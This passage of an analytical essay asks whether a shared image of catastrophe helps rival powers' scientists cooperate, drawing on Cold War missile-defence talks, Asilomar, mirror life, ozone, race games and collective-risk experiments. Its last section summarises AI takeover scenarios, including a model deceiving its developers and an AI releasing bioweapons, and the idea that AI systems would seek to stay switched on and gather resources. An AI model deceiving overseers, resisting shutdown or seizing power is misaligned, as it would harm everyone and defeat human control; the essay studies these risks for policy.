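Without defences, those 150 missiles would wreck the attacker's cities, so neither country has a reason to attack. A defence that could stop 200 missiles would do little against a full attack by 1,000, but it could stop all 150 surviving missiles. If both countries had such a defence, whichever struck first would escape retaliation. In a crisis, each would have a reason to attack before the other did, even if neither wanted a war.

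Kosygin thought this reasoning was monstrous. When the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and his foreign secretary raised the subject in London in February 1967, Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to notes in the US State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He said mankind could live in peace if all countries could perfect their defences. In June he told President Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than defences did, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) suggests that the Soviet Party leaders had never heard the case in any detail before, because nuclear doctrine belonged to the military.

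The scientists held a longer and calmer version of this argument in Moscow that December, at a three-day meeting under Pugwash auspices. The confidential record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), reports that the chemist Paul Doty opened for the Americans by saying that each side judged the other's plans cautiously and often overreacted. His colleague George Rathjens gave the example that the United States was already putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences. The Soviet academician Alexander Shchukin answered that improving one's defences was perfectly moral. When the Americans suggested permitting only a "thin" defence that would not upset the balance, he objected that it would be a cobweb and stop nothing.

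Nobody at the talks disputed how terrible a nuclear war would be. Doty said it hardly mattered whether each side had 200 missiles or 2,000, since either number could destroy the other as a society. But the two sides still disagreed about whether defences were good or bad. If anything, the memory of an earlier catastrophe made the American case against defences harder for the Soviet side to accept. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, recalled that the electrical engineer Jack Ruina had proposed a ban on defences in 1964. The Soviet side had not even thought the idea worth analysing, because memories of the destruction of the Second World War were "too vivid". Having lived through German air raids, they were unwilling to tell their public to do without air defences.

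The Americans had also changed their position since 1964, when they wanted to discuss defences separately. They now accepted the Soviet view that any limits should cover offensive and defensive weapons together, and several of their hosts welcomed this as new. The discussion of weapons ended with a list of questions for further study, but no agreement. Millionshchikov was not ready to take the ideas to his government. He said a leader would examine him like a student, and he did not like being unable to answer.

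In May 1972 the superpowers signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which allowed each side two defended areas, each with at most 100 interceptors. Its preamble begins with the shared image of catastrophe, that nuclear war would have devastating consequences for all mankind. It then adopts the American argument that limiting defences would help to curb the offensive arms race and reduce the risk of war.

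The scientists' part in this is less clear. Von Hippel credits Millionshchikov and the fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government. Rani, who relies mainly on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, finds strong evidence that informal talks in 1964 made the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation more sympathetic to the American view. His colleagues seem to have changed their minds more slowly, since the Moscow record shows them still arguing for missile defence three years later. Rani finds only limited evidence that the scientists then persuaded the Soviet leadership. She thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had simply decided that the defences would not work, in which case they lost little by giving them up.

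Both sides in the missile-defence talks already shared an image of nuclear war, so the talks are not a counterexample to the narrower claim. Even with that image, the scientists needed years of argument, in small meetings with people they trusted, to agree on what would make such a war less likely.

### Dangers that nobody had seen

Biologists have twice agreed on precautions against a danger that had never harmed anyone. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other American scientists publicly asked researchers worldwide to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines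 genetic material from different organisms.

Some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. Safer experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones would need sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous would be deferred. The US government turned much of this into official guidelines the next year, and relaxed them within a few years when no harm appeared.

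No accident had happened, but the participants had a definite idea of one, in which a common gut bacterium spreads cancer from person to person. They had worked it out from what they knew about the virus and the bacterium. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can form an image of catastrophe before any catastrophe occurs, as nuclear winter later showed for rival powers. Because the participants had such an image, the meeting is poor evidence that scientists can do without one.

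Asilomar is also weak evidence about talks between rivals. A few Soviet biologists attended, but most participants were Americans or came from countries friendly to the United States. Participants gave up little by accepting the rules, which let nearly everyone go back to work. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. At about that time, the Soviet government was setting up a large secret programme to use the new genetic techniques in such weapons, although it had signed the ban on them in 1972. The Asilomar rules made laboratory accidents less likely but did not restrain a government that wanted a dangerous organism.

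The more recent warning concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect it. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might cause disease in people, animals and plants, as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts.

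Some signatories explained their reasons in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. They described themselves as passionate defenders of free research and said they rarely called for bans. But they wanted work towards creating mirror bacteria to stop unless compelling evidence emerged that the risks were acceptable.

The warning led to a series of meetings and statements. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. That June the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted the first international conference on the subject, and Think Global Health reported plans for further meetings in Manchester and Singapore. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research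 funder only added the topic to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which also quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no moratorium had followed. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

Chinese scientists took part from the start. Researchers at Tianjin University and at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai co-wrote the *Science* article. One of the best-known critics, Ting Zhu of Westlake University, is also Chinese. His laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, and he says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium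 on early research.

This dispute does not divide scientists by country. Zhu objects to the timetable and to restrictions on his field, but that does not mean he thinks a mirror bacterium would be harmless. The two camps can picture the same disaster while disagreeing about how close it is. Zhu has more to lose from a moratorium than most of the signatories, but he also knows better than most how hard the work is.

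Mirror life is an encouraging case for anyone who wants American and Chinese scientists to discuss a hypothetical danger, but so far it has been an easy one. No army is known to want mirror bacteria, which would threaten its own population too, and no company makes money from them. Because nobody knows how to make them, scientists can renounce them without dismantling anything. The discussions have also involved biologists from many countries, so they are not a dialogue between rival powers in the way that Pugwash was. Scientists will have to give up more if a ban starts to cover useful early steps, such as drugs made from mirror-image molecules, and Zhu's objection starts from roughly this concern.

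### Ozone before and after the hole

People sometimes cite the ozone treaties as proof that governments act once they can see a catastrophe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The order of events after that is more awkward for the story:

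| Date | Event | What scientists knew about the ozone hole |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1985 | States sign the Vienna Convention, which promises research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs | They had published no account of it that the negotiators could use |
| 16 May 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin publish their paper on the hole in *Nature* | Springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s |
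| 16 September 1987 | States sign the Montreal Protocol, which will halve the consumption of CFCs | They suspected CFCs, but research aircraft were still collecting the evidence over Antarctica |

Governments had thus agreed on a treaty before they heard of the ozone hole. They had not agreed on cuts, which is some evidence that a calculation alone was not enough to secure them. But the discovery did not set the timetable, because governments had already decided at Vienna to resume negotiations and aim for a protocol in 1987.

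The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later argued in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that the ozone hole did not drive the Montreal agreement. Its cause was still uncertain and the standard models had not predicted it, so the negotiators set it aside and worked from forecasts of global ozone loss. The political scientist Karen Litfin, who interviewed many participants for *Ozone Discourses*, doubted that people could ignore it so easily. She thought the hole made a precautionary agreement more acceptable even though it was officially excluded from the negotiations.

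Benedick took part in the negotiations, but he also had reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight. Litfin's account seems a more plausible description of how people think, although it is hard to test. Negotiators who had seen satellite pictures of the hole could leave it out of their arguments more easily than they could forget it. The evidence is consistent with the image having helped, but it doesn't show that the image was necessary. In 1990, after scientists had firmly linked the hole to CFCs, governments agreed to phase the gases out completely, though by then industry was also developing substitutes.

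The ozone talks are too different from Pugwash to settle the narrower claim. They were negotiations between governments, and the hardest bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, which were allies. The Soviet Union signed after winning an exception for factories already under construction. Giving up CFCs cost money but left no country open to attack.

They do show that scientific cooperation begun for other reasons can produce an image of catastrophe. Farman's measurements came from Halley Bay, a station British scientists set up in 1956 for the International Geophysical Year. They had recorded ozone there for almost thirty years before anyone had reason to be frightened by the results.

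## How could a shared image help, and what do experiments show?

Scientists from rival powers can meet without a shared image of catastrophe, but one might make their talks more likely or more productive. It could help in at least four ways, not all of which depend on how vivid the image is.

A shared image might raise the loss a government expects from rivalry, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its harm. A government that expects to lose more from an arms race has more reason to stay out of one. A shared image also lets each side know that the other sees the danger. Eisenhower and Zhukov each found out what the other thought of atomic dust in Geneva in 1955, though they probably taught each other nothing about it.

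Within each country, an image can move individuals to act, as the fallout from Castle Bravo seems to have moved Russell. It can also give them an excuse for talking to an adversary. A scientist whose neighbours suspect him of sympathy with the enemy can tell them that their own children are in danger. There seem to be no experiments on whether this excuse works, and the Cold War record is mixed. Muller still feared suspicion at home after signing the Manifesto, but by the 1960s heads of state were sending Pugwash their good wishes.

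### A race with a common danger

A small game, the prisoner's dilemma, shows how the expected loss works. Two rival states each choose whether to race for a new weapon or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because a state gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both states race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3.

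Now suppose that any race, even by one state, might end in a disaster that hits both. Call the expected loss D, and subtract it from both sides whenever anyone races. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 1 − D |
| **State races** | 4 − D | 2 − D |

If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 by holding back too and 4 − D by racing, so racing is worse when D is above 1. Mutual restraint is then stable, meaning neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But if the rival races, a state gets 1 − D by holding back and 2 − D by racing. Racing is better by 1 however large D is, because the state faces the same disaster either way, so mutual racing is also stable. A worse disaster makes the race worse for both states but gives neither a reason to stop first.

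*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a game with these two stable outcomes a trust dilemma, and argues that a race to superintelligence is one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. In terms of the game above, the two papers disagree about whether governments will treat D as larger than 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium can become stable if the perceived cost of a catastrophe is high enough.

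The game also shows how much trust restraint requires. If the rival holds back, a state gains D − 1 by having held back as well. If the rival races, it loses 1. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then pays when

p × (D − 1) > (1 − p) × 1, which simplifies to p > 1/D

A state must think its rival is more likely than not to hold back when D is 2, but a 20 percent chance is enough to break even when D is 5. Fear of a common disaster can therefore replace some trust, but never all of it.

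*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and victory is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation. An agreement would be stable unless one side put its chance of winning by defection at 74 percent or more, because the expected value of defecting (0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5) could then reach about 1, the value of cooperating. So a fairly modest risk can support an agreement, provided neither side is confident of victory.

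### Why one sceptic is enough to prevent restraint

Suppose both states agree that the disaster would do harm of 20. One thinks a race has a 10 percent chance of causing it, and the other thinks 2.5 percent:

0.10 × 20 = 2, and 0.025 × 20 = 0.5

The worried state, with D at 2, would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. But the sceptic does better by racing whatever the other state does. It gets 3.5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1.5 rather than 0.5 if the other races. The worried state can work this out, which leaves it a choice between 0 for racing and −1 for holding back. It races too, and by its own estimate gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have had from mutual restraint.

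The sceptic in this example can picture the same disaster as its rival and agrees about how terrible it would be. They disagree only about how likely it is. A shared picture of an AI catastrophe would likewise not settle a disagreement over its likelihood.

In the game, both states need a high enough D, and each needs to know that the other has one. If each has D at 2 but suspects that the other is probably a sceptic, p falls below one half and both race. A public event that frightens both sides at once could help, because each can see that the other is frightened. A joint statement with a number in it could also help. It makes no difference whether the states got D from a photograph or from a table of figures, so vividness helps only if it changes someone's estimate or makes that estimate easier for the other side to see.

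Talking is much cheaper than restraint. Imagine that a meeting costs each state 0.1 and has one chance in ten of leading to an agreement that inspectors can enforce. Even the sceptic values mutual restraint at 3 and mutual racing at 1.5, so the meeting is worth

0.1 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.15

which is more than it costs. The difference in D that prevents restraint need not prevent a meeting, and it gives the participants something to talk about. Governments also talked in 1946, without agreeing on anything. So the game supports a version of the claim about policy much better than it supports one about scientists' willingness to meet.

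One assumption in the game deserves suspicion, namely that a single racer is as dangerous as two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same bleak result for AI, because in its model a country that waits does nothing to reduce the danger from a rival that carries on. It contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps both sides alive. There, a first strike has some probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. If one ignores the cost of mounting the attack, striking pays only when the prize is worth more than

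(1 − π) × D / π

where D is now the full cost of the nuclear war that follows a failed strike. If π is 10 percent, the prize must exceed nine times that cost. A more terrible war is a stronger deterrent in that model, whereas in the AI race the size of the disaster drops out of the calculation altogether.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it always drops out. In its simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent when two countries race at full speed and 29 percent when one pauses alone for twelve months to do safety research. If both pause for twelve months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27 percent. In the game above, with harm at 20 and a rival that races, pausing is worth 1 − 5.8 = −4.8 and racing is worth 2 − 16 = −14, so a frightened state would pause even if its rival did not. But these figures depend on the assumption that the race ends when the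 first country arrives. If the other country still goes through its own dangerous period, the risk after a mutual pause of 24 months is 79 percent, rather than 7 percent.

### Known and unknown thresholds

Experimenters have tested versions of this problem with real money. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2008, with thirty groups of six students. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of it, describes the rules. Each player started with €40 and in each of ten rounds put €0, €2 or €4 into their group's common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they lost their remaining money to a simulated climate disaster with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

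A player who paid a fair share of €20 had €20 left. In a group that was going to fail, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €4 at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Half the groups succeeded at 90 percent risk, one in ten at 50 percent, and none at 10 percent. This is good evidence that expected loss matters, and that players can respond to it when given only a number. But a high expected loss did not guarantee success, since half the groups facing a 90 percent risk failed even though everyone in them knew that failure would almost certainly cost them nearly everything.

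The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then asked which kinds of uncertainty most harm cooperation. In 2012 they found that players cooperated just as well when they did not know exactly how bad the disaster would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much they had to contribute to prevent it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they measured how much of this second kind of uncertainty people could face and still cooperate.

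In one experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed at least 150. Others knew only that a computer would draw the number at random from a range centred on 150, after everyone had bought their chips.

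Theory predicts a sharp break at a particular width of the range. Suppose the group is on course to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers buying one expensive chip fewer. This saves €0.95, the price less the player's own €0.05 return. It also raises the chance of disaster by one part in the width of the range. If the range is 10 chips wide, the expected cost is 15/10 = €1.50, so the player buys the chip. If it is 20 wide, the cost is 15/20 = €0.75, and the player keeps the money. The break comes at

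15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips

The students behaved much as predicted:

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The last column is probably more interesting for diplomacy. Everyone in the experiment faced the same €15 loss and knew that everyone else did, but they stopped keeping their word once it was unclear where the danger began. Barrett had written in an earlier theoretical paper that the threat of a severe enough catastrophe enforces an agreement. The experiment suggests that the threat does this poorly unless people also know where the danger begins.

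A newer experiment tested whether cooperation could recover if scientists located the threshold partway through. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six, with rules close to Milinski's. Some groups knew they needed $120. The rest at first knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received a warning that narrowed the range. At a target of $120, the success rate would have been 90 percent for groups that knew the figure and 30 percent for uncertain groups that got no warning.

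A vague warning that the target lay between $84 and $156 raised success only to 40 percent, while a precise warning, with a range of $108 to $132, raised it to 70 percent. With ten groups in each version, the difference between 70 and 30 percent could still be chance, although the rise in contributions after the precise warning was statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning reached the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

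These results apply at least loosely to nuclear winter. Sagan suggested a threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, a fourfold range, and the superpowers had far more warheads than that. The laboratory evidence suggests that a threshold this uncertain would have been a poor basis for restraint, however frightening the prospect of nuclear winter. Scientists may contribute more by working out which actions are dangerous, which they can do using each other's data, than by describing the disaster in more detail.

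*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players in another collective-risk game did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Genuine free riders did not respond to the messages. The improvement came from cooperative players who kept contributing after the group had fallen behind.

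### Eighty million viewers

The players in these games had no picture of a catastrophe beyond an empty account. More than 80 million Americans saw a much better picture in November 1983, three weeks after the TTAPS group presented nuclear winter to the public, when they watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. Views about armaments and nuclear war did not change. The only surprise was a rally-round-the-flag effect that helped President Reagan.

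In a review of more than fifty studies, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) concluded that the film also made people think about nuclear war more often and expect worse medical care, less food and a smaller chance of surviving. The extra attention faded after several weeks. It also appeared among people who hadn't watched, so the publicity probably caused much of it. Studies repeatedly found no change in policy preferences. Part of the reason may be that 77 percent of Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear arms by both superpowers, which left few people to persuade.

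Some of the reactions were discouraging. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. People had become less keen to survive a nuclear war and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. But they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Stating an intention takes little effort, however. According to Fiske, people mostly contacted antinuclear groups for information, and the White House and Congress did not receive a flood of letters.

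Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, expected viewers to become less willing to act, because the film frightened them without showing a way out. He questioned 63 students before and after they watched it, and 316 who had not seen it. The viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while the non-viewers became somewhat more favourable to nuclear warfare. People chose whether to watch, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

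People in power drew conclusions that suited them. Secretary of State George Shultz said on television straight after the film that it showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, which had been the basis of American policy for decades. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that it had left him "greatly depressed" and determined to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. His administration went on deploying new missiles in Europe, while activists who had watched the same film wanted the missiles frozen.

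Fiske found a clearer link between images and action among the few people who were already active. Ordinary Americans described nuclear war mostly in abstract terms, such as "utter destruction", and did nothing about it. Antinuclear activists thought about it for several minutes a day and had more concrete images, of screaming people or burning buildings. They also believed that citizens could prevent a war but that nobody could survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed instead that a war would come and that they could live through it.

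Both groups took nuclear war seriously, but they prepared for it in incompatible ways because they had different ideas of what would work. The evidence is correlational, however, and years of campaigning could easily give a person vivid images of what they campaign against. If something similar holds for scientists, the physicists may have come to Pugwash partly because they thought they knew something useful and that governments might listen.

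Research on health and safety messages also suggests that people need a way to act on their fear. *There is something to fear* (University of Illinois, 2015) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier research. It covers 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people, on messages meant to frighten people into changing their attitudes or behaviour. On average the messages worked, with an effect of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put the average person who received one ahead of about 61 percent of those who did not. The messages worked better when they told people that they could do something about the danger.

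Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfired, but that may be too strong. The two experiments in *Apocalypse Soon?* support the idea that dire messages about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting global warming. An average effect across hundreds of samples is better evidence than two experiments, but most of those samples concern dangers that, unlike nuclear war, a person can avoid alone by seeing a doctor or giving up cigarettes.

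### Fear of the disaster and fear of the rival

An image of catastrophe usually includes one's own death, and psychologists have found that thinking about death can make people more hostile to outsiders. *Existential Threat Fuels Worldview Defense, but not after Priming Autonomy Orientation* describes an experiment with 156 people in which those who had thought about death were more supportive of defending American interests abroad by military means than those who had thought about pain. The effect disappeared when the experimenters first got people to think about making their own choices.

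Pyszczynski, Motyl and colleagues (2012), in *Drawing attention to global climate change decreases support for war*, tested whether a danger common to everyone would work differently. In one experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War*, they asked 56 American students about a possible war with Iran. Students who had thought about their own death supported the war more, but those who had also imagined the global consequences of climate change did not. Imagining the common danger thus removed the increase in support that followed thoughts of death, a narrower result than the paper's title might suggest.

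In another experiment, conducted in January 2009 during an Israeli invasion of Gaza, the researchers questioned 100 Muslim students who were Palestinian citizens of Israel. Thinking about death and climate change together increased support for peaceful coexistence with Israeli Jews among students with a strong sense of common humanity, but slightly reduced that support among those with a weak sense of it. Thinking about a common danger may therefore help most among people who already feel some kinship with the other side. Many scientists who attend international conferences presumably feel that kinship, but the ministers they report to may not.

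These samples are small, and a more recent result points the other way. King and Williamson (2024), in *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, found that reminders of climate change, like reminders of death, made people more inclined to disparage outsiders. Their sample of 273 college-age participants was larger than either of the earlier two, but they presented the study as a conference poster with few details. A review article, *Destined to die but not to wage war* (2013), had already argued that existential threat can contribute to either escalation or de-escalation. That seems about right, so a frightened public may not want talks.

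The game helps to explain why fear can go either way. A common disaster such as fallout raises D, which falls on both sides. A surprise attack by the enemy is also a catastrophe, but its image lowers what a state expects to get if it holds back while its rival races. Suppose that a state comes to see this outcome as conquest, worth −5 instead of 1 before subtracting D. It now loses 7 instead of 1 if its trust proves mistaken. With D still at 2, restraint pays only when

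p × 1 > (1 − p) × 7, or p > 87.5 percent

D would have to rise from 2 to 8 to get back to 50 percent. With a harm of 20, that means a 40 percent chance of disaster. So an image that makes people fear their rival can easily outweigh one that makes them fear the race.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that fear of nuclear war was widespread during the Cold War, yet each superpower also saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival and kept building weapons. The same bomb can be seen both as a shared danger and as a threat from a rival, as seems to have happened among Soviet generals and physicists in the 1950s.

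A recent experiment suggests that even a simple game can set off competitive fear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game about developing AI. In each round, a player could choose safe development or a faster, more profitable unsafe kind. Unsafe choices built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. The researchers traced unsafe play to early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, not to appetite for risk alone. Because the risk fell only on the player who took it, the experiment could not show whether a danger shared with the opponent would change behaviour.

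### From students to scientists

Laboratory games are good at isolating causes. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only how precisely a group knew the number of chips it needed, so they could show that uncertainty about this threshold ruined cooperation. No historian could run such a test on the arms race. The finding that cooperation depends on a known threshold has also held in another country and under different rules. It seems reasonable to expect the same basic difficulty among states, because their leaders also have to guess what others will do.

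Other features of these games resemble scientist dialogues less closely. The experimenters told the players the probabilities and the losses, whereas rival governments argue about both. The players were anonymous, met for perhaps an hour, risked only small sums and could not attack one another. None had a minder, a security clearance or a colleague at home who might call them a traitor. In most of the games, they spoke only for themselves.

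In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) changed this last feature by letting players elect representatives and vote them out. Voters favoured representatives who gave little and left others to make up the difference. Scientists at a dialogue have no voters and no power to make concessions, which may make them easier to talk to than diplomats, but a government that chose them can stop them from coming.

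Officials may also respond less than students to new information. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* describes an experiment with policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate talks, which the researchers partly repeated with 113 business students. When both groups saw the same forecasts, the policymakers changed their estimates less. If this is typical, student samples exaggerate how much new information about a danger would influence a government. Specialists with decades of experience in a subject may be even harder to persuade, though a calculation they can check themselves might persuade them where a film would not.

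These experiments measured contributions of money, opinions about war and intentions to join a campaign, but not whether anyone would agree to meet a rival. A direct test, which nobody seems to have tried, would show some scientists from two rival states a vivid account of a shared disaster, give others only an estimate of the same risk, and then invite them all to a series of meetings.

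## Do American and Chinese experts picture the same AI catastrophe?

Unlike the players in the climate games, who knew exactly what they stood to lose, AI experts who all say they fear a catastrophe may be thinking of different things, such as an attack by machines, an attack by terrorists, or a slow loss of human influence.

### Takeover, attack and slow decline

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is probably the best-known detailed account of a sudden takeover. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models, so the Americans are afraid to slow down when they find signs that a newer model is deceiving them. In the worse of the two endings, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty and design a joint successor to enforce it. In 2030 this successor releases biological weapons in major cities,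 and drones hunt down the survivors.

Americans and Chinese die together in this story, as a shared image of catastrophe requires. But they die after their governments have trusted an agreement, so the story is awkward to tell at the start of negotiations.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the American AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the general case for expecting AI to kill everyone. Developers train AI systems without being able to choose exactly what the systems will want. A superintelligent system would therefore probably want something its makers did not intend, and would have no reason to keep people alive while pursuing it. The book includes a story about how humanity might die, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow it, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess computer without knowing which moves will beat him. If they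 are right, any detailed picture of the disaster will probably be wrong, and people have to be persuaded by the argument instead. The Carnegie Endowment has interviewed Soares about how the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence.

An AI-assisted attack is easier to picture because people have already tried similar attacks without AI. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and harmed nobody, partly because it had used a vaccine strain. An AI system that pointed out such mistakes could turn a failed attack into an epidemic. A criminal gang that could not write its own software might use AI agents to break into a city's water or power network.

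This image has a diplomatic advantage because neither government needs to be the villain. In Munich in February 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. *Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Chinese essays, followed up on those talks. One chapter is about how people perceive even this risk differently.

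*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without an attack. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need people as staff and customers. If AI takes over most of this work, governments and companies could prosper without people and would have less reason to serve them. Each step might look sensible, since AI would do the job better and a country that refused to use it would fall behind. The decline would happen without a single memorable event like the bombing of Hiroshima.

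Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject superintelligence and takeover as a guide to policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because companies, hospitals and courts adopt new methods slowly. They accept that AI can do serious harm, but they think that trying to confine powerful AI to a few closely watched companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences that help against many dangers, such as software security. Rapid progress in AI models since 2025 doesn't by itself refute them, since much of their argument is about adoption. Their argument is weaker against fears of an engineered epidemic, because one could happen without AI being widely adopted.

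### How far apart are the experts?

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5 or 10 percent chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Because the question combined extinction with loss of power, two researchers who answered 10 percent may have had different disasters in mind.

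In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts the reasons for their views. The experts fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, so sceptics might change their minds if they heard the arguments properly.

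In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, how likely various disasters were to kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. For AI, the median specialist said 12 percent and the median superforecaster about 2 percent. For nuclear weapons, the estimates were 8 and 4 percent. The two groups were closer together on nuclear war, as one would expect if a familiar image helps people to agree. For extinction, however, specialists' estimates were seven or eight times as high as superforecasters' for both dangers. People who share an image of nuclear war can evidently still disagree about how likely the worst outcome is.

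The institute then ran a smaller study, which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose 22 people who strongly disagreed. Those in the worried group were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. For about two months in 2023 they read and discussed one another's arguments. They also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. These were their median estimates:

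| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% |
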